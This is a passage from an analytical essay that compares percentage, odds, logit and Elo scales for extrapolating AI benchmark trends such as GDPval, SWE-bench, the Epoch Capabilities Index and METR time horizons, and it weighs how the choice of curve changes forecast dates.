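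A fairer test lets the forecaster update the line as new scores arrive. The table shows the score each scale would have forecast for GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9%, first with the line fitted to the frontier models and then with GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 added.

| Latest model in the fit | Raw | Log | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 66% | 105% | 55% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | 77% | 106% | 69% | 79% |
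| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82% | 101% | 78% | 83% |

The logit line is closest in every row, but after the first row it beats the raw line by only about two points at most. The log line hardly improves because GPT-5.2's score lay almost exactly on it, so adding that score barely moved the line. The three rows are successive forecasts of the same model's score, not three separate tests.

The Gompertz curve fitted to the human's wins, one of the asymmetric curves, did better than any of the four straight lines. It had the smallest misses on the original three scores, and it forecast 64% for December, 74% for March and 80% for April, with an average miss of 7 points. When fitted to all six scores, it has a typical miss of 2.2 points, compared with 4.4 for the logit line, 4.7 for the log line and 5.6 for the raw line.

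This could mean that GDPval scores approach 100% faster than a logistic curve does. But the scores would look much the same if they followed a logistic curve and either progress sped up after August 2025 or ties became more frequent. Fitting the Gompertz curve to the AI's wins instead gives only 65% for April, 20 points too low, so an asymmetric curve improves the forecast only if it approaches 100% faster than a logistic curve.

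### Did progress slow down?

The scale also affects whether progress appears to slow in the later scores. The next table shows the gain per year from Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking and from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4.

| Scale | Yearly gain, August to December 2025 | Yearly gain, December 2025 to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 66 points | 53 points | −21% |
| Log | 1.14 | 0.69 | −40% |
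| Odds | 4.4 wins per loss | 10.6 wins per loss | +144% |
| Logit | 2.8 | 3.0 | +7% |

For the same scores, the rate of progress fell by a fifth when measured in percentage points, more than doubled when measured in odds, and stayed about the same when measured in logits.

If progress had continued at exactly 2.8 logits a year after December, GPT-5.4 would have scored 82.3%. The yearly gain would still have fallen from 66 percentage points to 50, so a steady trend on the logit scale would produce about the same slowdown in percentage points.

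The data are too imprecise to show whether the underlying pace changed. With n = 220, the standard error of the change between the two intervals is about 26 points a year on the raw scale and 1.4 logits a year on the logit scale, much larger than the changes themselves. The trend also depends on which model's score is used for December. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 74.1%, the best available at the time, the yearly gain falls from 3.3 to 2.3 logits, and only the odds scale still shows progress speeding up.

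From March to April, the gain slowed on all four scales, to 14 points or 1.05 logits a year. But that rate is based on a 1.9-point difference over seven weeks, so if GPT-5.5 had scored two points higher, the apparent rate would have doubled.

### Logistic forecasts on other benchmarks

Researchers were fitting S-shaped curves to AI scores before GDPval existed. An early paper, Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), related scores to the computing power used in training rather than to release dates. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict a model's overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not its performance on individual tasks. Ho and colleagues also cite Owen for the point that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

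Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Two used a logistic curve to predict scores directly from either release date or training compute. The other four used a straight line to forecast a general measure of ability, then a logistic curve to convert it into a benchmark score. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's scores on other benchmarks.

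They applied the methods to 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date and split them into four groups, then fitted each method to the earlier groups and forecast the next one. For the best models in each group, these were the typical errors (root mean square):

| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
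| Through Elo | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

A direct logistic fit to release dates, the method used for GDPval's logit line, was off by 12.5 points, close to that line's average miss of 13 points on GDPval. Adding a general measure of ability reduced the error by a quarter to a third in forecasts that started from release dates. Pimpale and colleagues warn that some of their test windows covered only two months, so the results are weak evidence about longer forecasts. All six methods use a logistic curve for the final score, so the test doesn't show whether a straight line in percentages would have done better.

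They then used the Elo method to forecast three benchmarks for January 2026:

- SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in Python software
- Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks
- RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which 1 is the human expert baseline

These forecasts use a straight line to predict Elo from date, then a logistic curve to predict score from Elo. The predicted score therefore follows a logistic curve over time, which is a straight line on the logit scale. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues scaled the curve to level off at 1.67, their estimate of the highest possible score.

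The outcomes are in Epoch AI's review of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The survey covered the same three benchmarks, so the median human forecast is a useful comparison.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Median human forecast, end of 2025 | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
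| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The logistic forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. In logits, it was 0.46 too high and 0.85 too low. A different scale wouldn't obviously have fixed both errors, because a curve that rises faster would have reduced the error on Cybench but increased it on SWE-bench Verified. The human forecasters didn't have to use any particular curve, yet on each benchmark they missed in the same direction as the logistic forecast and by a similar amount.

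Epoch AI's explanations of the human forecasters' errors have little to do with scales. Many forecasters expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and some thought the test would be hard. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters argued that scores would soon approach the top because they were already on the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores didn't end the year nearer 90%. Between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's tasks are probably faulty, and models had together solved only 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's own tests. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%, so a lower ceiling may explain part of their forecast error.

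How people set up the models can matter more than the choice of curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software tools that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62.2% in the best public system known to use it. The table's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best public systems. With the simple tools, the forecasts were only 54% and 55%.

The RE-Bench forecast predicted a score of 1 in about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date was at least a year earlier than predicted. It was still within the interval, but the interval was so wide that almost any outcome would have fallen inside it. The score of 1.13 also comes from only five of the seven tasks. The forecast may have been too low partly because it assumed simple tools, as no results from more carefully tuned systems were public.

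The central forecast for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Pimpale and colleagues note that all their intervals extend further after the central forecast than before it.

Ho and colleagues did a similar check on their combined measure of AI capability, which is proportional to the logit of a benchmark score. A straight line fitted to the frontier at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They attribute this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose a start date just before those models appeared to make the test as hard as possible. As with GDPval after August 2025, the line was too low because progress sped up.

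### A good fit can still give a bad forecast

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how the scores of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, would change during training. The model's developers published many intermediate versions of it. The paper fits curves to the first 80,000 training steps, then forecasts the scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many.

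One study compared three methods of predicting scores on ten multiple-choice tests. The first fitted a logistic curve to the logarithm of the number of training steps, an approach the study credits to Owen. The second used an exponential curve based on how well the model predicted ordinary text. The third, the study's own method, measured how well the model predicted each word of solutions written by an expert, in this case a stronger AI model.

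On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, all three methods fitted the early scores well, with R² above 0.9. But the logistic forecast for the final score was off by 10.5 points and the exponential forecast by 9.4, while Patel and colleagues' own method was off by 0.3. They report that the exponential forecast was too high.

The logistic curve did better on some other tests, but its accuracy was inconsistent. It was almost exact on OpenBookQA and had the smallest error of the three methods on BoolQ, at 3.4 points. However, it missed by 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA. Its average error over the ten tests was 5.5 points, compared with 5.9 for the exponential curve and 2.4 for Patel and colleagues' method.

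These results come from one model's training rather than a series of releases, and none of the methods fitted a straight line to percentage scores. They do show that a curve with a high R² on early scores can still have a large error on later ones. Like Pimpale and colleagues' results, they also suggest that a better measure of ability can improve a forecast more than a different curve can. Patel and colleagues cite earlier work by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of such curves extrapolate reliably.

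### Filling in missing scores is a different test

Two larger studies compare scales directly, but they test predictions of hidden scores rather than future ones. A hidden score usually lies among other scores from the same period, including those of similar models, whereas a forecast goes beyond all existing scores, where the scales disagree most.

Ho and colleagues compared a logistic curve with what they call a "clipped linear" function, a straight line in percentages that goes flat at 0% and 100%. Owen had considered this alternative before them. They divided 1,324 scores into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine.

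| Measure | Logistic | Clipped straight line |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC (lower is better) | −6,490 | −6,472 |

The mean squared errors correspond to typical misses of 9.7 percentage points for the clipped line and 9.9 for the logistic curve. The logistic curve does slightly better on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Ho and colleagues concluded that the two perform about equally well.

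This is unsurprising, because the two curves are so similar between about 20% and 80%.

The evidence for the logit is slightly clearer in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison of transformations, where the logit and probit tied with a median error of 4.62 points. With the same prediction method, replacing each score with its rank among all the scores on the same benchmark gave a median error of 4.66 points. The 15 most accurate combinations of transformation and prediction method all used one of these three transformations.

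The logit helped, but its advantage over untransformed percentages was modest. A separate comparison, used to choose between methods, included only those that could predict every missing score. The best combination with untransformed percentages came ninth, behind eight that used logits, probits or ranks. Those eight had median errors between 8.9% and 9.5% of the score being predicted. The near-tie between logits and ranks suggests that much of the benefit comes from spreading out crowded scores near 0% and 100%, which several transformations can do.

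Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a test closer to forecasting. For each of 27 models, they used data only from models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Some of this improvement is automatic, because they counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error. They used only the logit scale, so the test doesn't compare scales. Above all, the method needs results from the new model, whereas a GDPval forecast has to predict the score of a model that doesn't exist yet.

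### A forecast that is still open

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, made a longer forecast that also assumes a straight line on the logit scale. They took tasks from a US government database of occupations, kept those where AI could help by handling text, and asked experienced workers to rate the AI's answers from 1 to 9. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it as minimally sufficient without edits. Like GDPval's win rate, the success rate can't exceed 100%, but an answer can succeed without matching a human's work.

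Their model is

logit(p) = α + δR + β log₁₀ T,

where R is the AI model's release date and T is the time a human needs for the task. The coefficient δ is the yearly gain in logits, and it is the same for short and long tasks. Extending the trend gave success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029. The version from July 2026, with more than 60,000 ratings, forecasts 88% to 97% by 2030 (Mertens and colleagues had about 17,000 ratings in the first version).

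The new range is for a year later than the original, which may explain why it looks more optimistic. In the July version, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, or about 0.35 logits a year. At that pace, the original range of 80% to 95% would become 85% to 96% a year later, close to the new forecast.

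This pace is about a quarter of the 1.49 logits a year in the GDPval fit, but the two measures differ. Mertens and colleagues' frontier group contains several models per quarter, including small ones such as GPT-5 mini, while the GDPval line uses only the highest scores. The tasks are also different, and Mertens and colleagues count acceptable answers, whereas GDPval counts answers that beat an expert's.

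The four scales again give different forecasts. Using the rounded figures of 60% and 70%, a straight line gives these success rates for the start of 2030:

| Scale | Forecast for the start of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Odds | 84% |
| Logit | 92% |
| Raw | 105% |
| Log | 120% |

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that other curves could give substantially different dates, especially near 100%. In their first version, they report similar results with a complementary log-log curve, the same shape as the Gompertz curve fitted to the human's wins on GDPval. They also call their forecast an upper bound, because progress could slow if computing power is limited or algorithms improve more slowly. Within four months, however, GDPval scores had risen faster than the logit line forecast.

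## What happens when an unbounded measure replaces the percentage?

Several popular measures of AI progress have no maximum, including Elo ratings, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. A straight line through one of them never predicts an impossible score. But each measure comes from fitting a logistic curve to test results, so forecasts that use it still depend on a scale its designers chose.

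### Elo ratings are logits in other units

Elo, a rating system from chess, converts the difference between two players' ratings into a probability of winning. A player who leads by d points wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The odds of winning are therefore 10^(d/400). Taking natural logarithms gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = d × ln 10 / 400 ≈ d / 173.7,

so one logit is about 174 Elo points.

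| Win rate | Odds | Logit | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 512 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 798 |

Against a fixed opponent, a straight line in Elo is also a straight line on the logit scale. On GDPval, GPT-4o is 338 Elo points behind the human experts, o3 is 106 behind and Claude Opus 4.1 is 17 behind. The line fitted to these three frontier scores rises by 259 points a year and reaches a lead of 512 points in August 2027, the same date as on the logit scale.

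Elo ratings can also be turned back into percentages, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company subtracts 500 from a model's rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0% and 100%. Each percentage point is then worth 20 Elo points, so this percentage rises in a straight line when the logit does. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a bounded score was calculated before choosing a scale for it.

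### Why GDPval-AA ratings don't give a win rate against humans

When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it reported Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the test, instead of a win rate against professionals. The table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) uses version 2 of GDPval-AA.

GDPval-AA uses the 220 public GDPval tasks but replaces the human graders with AI. In the current version, 2.1, each model works in an isolated computing environment for up to 250 turns and submits finished files. One of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then compares two models' submissions with the models' identities hidden. Artificial Analysis first samples a balanced mix of pairings, then concentrates on models with similar ratings because those comparisons are the most informative. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the results, counting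 a tie as half a win for each side.

These comparisons determine only the differences between ratings, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every predicted win rate unchanged. Artificial Analysis anchors the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. A rating of 1866 therefore corresponds to a win rate of about 82% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it doesn't measure how the model compares with human experts.

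Version 2's scale had a closer connection to people because Artificial Analysis anchored it with human professional work, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a reference page about the benchmark. But Ethan Mollick objected in June 2026 that the humans' rating was unclear and that the judges were AI models, as Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports. A forecaster needs the humans' rating on the same scale to convert a model's rating into a win rate against humans.

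The human experts' rating can be estimated tentatively from a model that took both tests. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with the experts on the original GDPval, which corresponds to a lead of 300 Elo points. If that lead carried over to GDPval-AA v2, where OpenAI's table rates GPT-5.5 at 1,493.7, the experts' rating would be about 1,194. The last column below shows the win rates against humans that this rating would imply.

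| Model | GDPval-AA v2 rating | Implied win rate against GPT-5.5 | Inferred win rate against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,759.6 | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,747.8 | 81% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,600.1 | 65% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,493.7 | 50% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,348.8 | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 962.3 | 4% | 21% |

If this calculation were valid, AI would have passed 95% by July 2026, more than a year before the logit line's date. But it would also mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does worse against professionals than o3 did in 2025, which is hard to believe.

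The calculation assumes that the same difference in quality produces the same win rate with AI judges as with human graders. Human graders often disagree, which keeps win rates closer to 50%. If AI judges are more consistent, their Elo gaps will be larger. If the gaps are twice as large as human graders would produce, GPT-5.6 Sol's inferred win rate against humans falls from 96% to 92%, and the model hasn't reached the milestone. The two tests also count ties differently, and the models may have used different tools and settings.

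### Why ratings from different versions don't form a trend

*AI Benchmark Update* (2026), a newsletter dated 20 June, gave Claude Fable 5 a GDPval-AA rating of 1,932, most likely on the first version of the benchmark. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's table gave the same model 1,759.6 on version 2. The two ratings are on different scales, so the 172-point drop (about one logit) doesn't mean the model got worse.

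If only the anchor had moved, every rating would have changed by the same amount, and a forecaster could correct for it by subtracting that amount. But changing the judges, tools or fitting method can also stretch or compress the gaps between models. When Artificial Analysis changed only the fitting method for AA-Briefcase, the ratings shifted while the order of the models stayed largely the same. A forecast date depends on the gaps as well as the order, so all the ratings in a trend line must come from the same version.

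In late November 2026, the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had these ratings for some of the leading models, each at its highest listed setting:

| Model | Release | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1866 ± 26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | October 2026 | 1857 ± 25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 2026 | 1856 ± 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1830 ± 27 |
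| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | November 2026 | 1809 ± 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1730 ± 18 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Opus 5, released two months earlier, by 136 points, which implies it would win about 69% of their comparisons. No model released in October or November is rated higher than Opus 5.5, but the top three are so close that their order could easily be due to chance. No OpenAI model is in the top 15.

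### How the Epoch Capabilities Index spaces out models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Like the framework of Ho and colleagues, it describes a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores. If C follows a straight line over time, the benchmark score again follows a straight line on the logit scale.

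*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains how this formula sets the distances between models. On a benchmark with α = 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. This distance depends on σ being the logistic function, and a different S-shaped curve would give a different distance for the same scores.

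The table shows how much this matters near 100%. It gives the distance from 95% to 99% as a multiple of the distance from 50% to 75%, for five curves that could replace σ.

| Curve | Distance from 95% to 99%, relative to 50% to 75% |
|---|---|
| Gompertz, AI's successes | 1.9 |
| Logistic | 1.5 |
| Normal (probit) | 1.0 |
| Gompertz, AI's failures | 0.6 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0.16 |

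Using many benchmarks reduces this problem, because a model that scores near 100% on one test may score 50% on a harder one, where the curves are more alike. Lewis expects a different curve to change some gaps between individual models but leave the broad trend much the same. Even replacing each model's index value with its rank among all models gives similar results, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

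The bigger difficulty is that the tests change along with the models. If progress slows but new benchmarks separate models more sharply, scores can keep rising quickly. Using the formula to distinguish this from steady progress requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can be used to rank the models but not to measure the distances between them.

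Lewis applies this to the apparent acceleration in 2024, the year in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the pace of progress nearly doubled. Reasoning models appeared around then, and so did many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks may suit reasoning models especially well. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have an average α about 1.5 times that of earlier ones. So the models may have improved faster, or the index may have begun to measure more of what they were good at. Lewis calls the evidence for the second explanation far from conclusive.

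The index's zero and units are also arbitrary. GPT-5's value was originally 2.7 and is now 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. This kind of change doesn't affect a forecast date if the forecaster converts every model's value and the milestone in the same way, but changing the curve can.

### Time horizons and success rates

METR's time horizon has more familiar units. Software professionals complete a set of tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which this curve predicts success half the time. As Lewis writes it, the formula is

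P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the AI's 50% horizon and α measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)^α. If α is 1, this is a Bradley–Terry contest in which the AI has strength h and the task has strength t. A model with a two-hour horizon then succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

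If the horizon doubles every four months, the odds of success on tasks of any fixed length grow by a factor of 2^α over the same period, so the logit of the success rate rises in a straight line. Forecasting exponential growth in horizons is therefore equivalent to extending a straight line through the logit of the success rate.

This also explains why high reliability can take a long time to reach even when the horizon grows rapidly. With α = 1, a model needs a horizon of 38 hours to succeed on 95% of two-hour tasks and 198 hours to succeed on 99% of them. If the horizon starts at two hours and doubles every four months, it takes 17 months to reach 95% and another nine and a half to reach 99%. If α is 0.5, both waits are twice as long.

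A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

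### The same data can look linear or exponential

METR's time horizons appear to rise exponentially, while its raw scores, the percentages of tasks that models complete, rise roughly linearly. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon is nearly a linear function of the raw score, and that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. Charts of raw scores and log horizons therefore look almost the same, apart from the axis labels.

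Each doubling of a model's horizon adds roughly the same number of points to its score, because every model attempts the same tasks and their lengths are spread fairly evenly on a log scale. If the lengths covered 17 doublings exactly evenly, from one second to about 36 hours, each doubling of the horizon would add about a seventeenth of the tasks, or 6 percentage points, to the score. This pattern holds only while the horizon is well inside the range of task lengths, and each doubling adds fewer points near the longest tasks.

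The apparent size of the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends on the axis. Lewis gives their horizons as 293 and 719 minutes. On a linear scale, the gain of 426 minutes makes one model update a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd as an account of capability. On a log scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings, which corresponds to about 8 percentage points of raw score.

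Lewis also suggests that the exponential may reflect how people work more than how AI improves. In this account, the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the task's difficulty. If the difficulty AI can handle rises by a constant amount each year, the human time those tasks require will grow exponentially, even though the AI's ability has grown linearly. Studies of human response times give this some support, since they usually find that times vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. Task length also depends on whose time is measured. METR's own engineers finished maintenance tasks on its code about ten times as fast as the contractors did.

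Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to relate human time to AI difficulty with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

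The task set creates a similar problem. METR's shortest tasks, roughly the easiest quarter, mostly come from one collection, and most of the longer ones come from another. The longer tasks seem to separate models more sharply, so progress could appear to speed up when models move from the first collection to the second. Models made that move in about 2024, when the Epoch Capabilities Index also appears to accelerate. Lewis argues that the two measures may share a distortion and so may not confirm each other.

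The mixture also means that better performance can lower a model's horizon. If every short task that Opus 4.6 failed is changed to a success in the data, its horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### Has the growth of time horizons started to slow?

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons. In their fit, growth slows from June 2025, and there is a ceiling on the length of tasks AI can do. METR's logistic curve describes how a single model's success varies with task length, so it doesn't imply such a ceiling.

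Later models make an early ceiling hard to defend. A standard logistic curve starts to slow at half its maximum. GPT-5 came out about two months after June 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the slowdown began in June, a standard curve passing near GPT-5 would level off below about 4 hours 35 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 53 minutes is slightly above that limit, and Opus 4.6's is almost 12 hours.

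METR says it prefers an exponential trend because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, though that doesn't rule out a ceiling. It also points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The data don't show whether growth is faster than exponential, either. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, fitted four trends to the models' underlying ability, which in that analysis rises with the logarithm of the horizon. The four trends were about equally good at predicting data not used in the fitting. The table gives the average forecast dates for two 50% horizons. Some forecasters associate the second, 125 years, with fully automated coding.

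| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth in the horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

As with the GDPval scores, the forecast dates differ more when the milestone is further away. The dates from the three rising trends differ by ten months for a one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon.

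In a reply to the post, a METR researcher noted that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the linear trend or a power law that grows only slightly faster. The post's author then refitted the four trends to all the available models and still found little difference in how well they predicted the data.

The post also shows that the required success rate can matter a lot. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the length at which a model completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks is shorter than the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The two lengths are equal at a 50% success rate, but at 80% the post estimates the first at 0.8 minutes and the second at 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with about 15 minutes in METR's original paper.

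The size of that gap is disputed. A statistician who works with METR also averaged over tasks of varying difficulty but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. They suggested that the post had overestimated the variation in difficulty by including tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. But the choice of definition changes the forecast dates much less than it changes the horizons. On the linear trend, it delays a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

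### The latest horizons and how reliable they are

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

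At that pace, the horizon would reach four working weeks after two more doublings, in about late June 2027. This is earlier than all three average dates in the table above, but within the 95% intervals of the power-law and quadratic trends. The linear trend's interval doesn't start until March 2028. The comparison is rough because METR has added longer tasks since the forum post, but the new results make the linear forecast look too slow.

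A horizon can grow without limit only if longer tasks keep being added to the test. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the expanded set. The underlying data are still successes and failures on a fixed list of tasks, so the raw score cannot exceed 100%. At 6 points per doubling, a two-point error in the raw score changes the horizon by about 26%. Near the top of the range, the same error changes it by more.

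METR (2026) also warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons by less. On a log scale, a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at the current pace.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

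On a log scale, multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up by 1.2 doublings without changing its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, the forecast date for every milestone moves a little over four months earlier. An error that grew with task length would also change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people.

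### Does a forecast need natural units?

Two essays from 2026 argue that no available axis has natural units for AI capability. Lewis compares the problem to measuring temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a benchmark point, an Elo point or a doubling of the time horizon always represents the same gain in capability. The forum post that warned against extending trend lines on most benchmarks compares scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretch some parts and shrink others. Its author made a partial exception for GDPval and is also less worried about time horizons and Elo ratings.

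If the essays are right, many common claims about AI progress are neither definitely true nor definitely false. Someone who says that capability is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, is comparing distances on a scale whose distances may be arbitrary. For example, the GDPval scores from late 2025 and early 2026 show progress slowing when measured in percentage points but speeding up when measured in odds. If capability has no natural units, neither description is more correct.

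A forecast of the score itself avoids this objection. Whether graders prefer or accept an AI's work in 95% of comparisons by a given date depends on their decisions, not on the axis. The forecaster needs a scale on which the trend will stay straight, but equal steps on that scale don't have to represent equal gains in capability. A reader of the second essay made a similar point, questioning whether a scale warped to make past progress look straight would predict worse than a natural one.

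The same objection applies when the forecaster draws conclusions from the score. Lewis recommends replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones, and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's effects, because people already know why they care about them. People can answer "Should I care about unemployment doubling?" without converting anything into units of capability, but the effect of a doubled time horizon on employment is uncertain.
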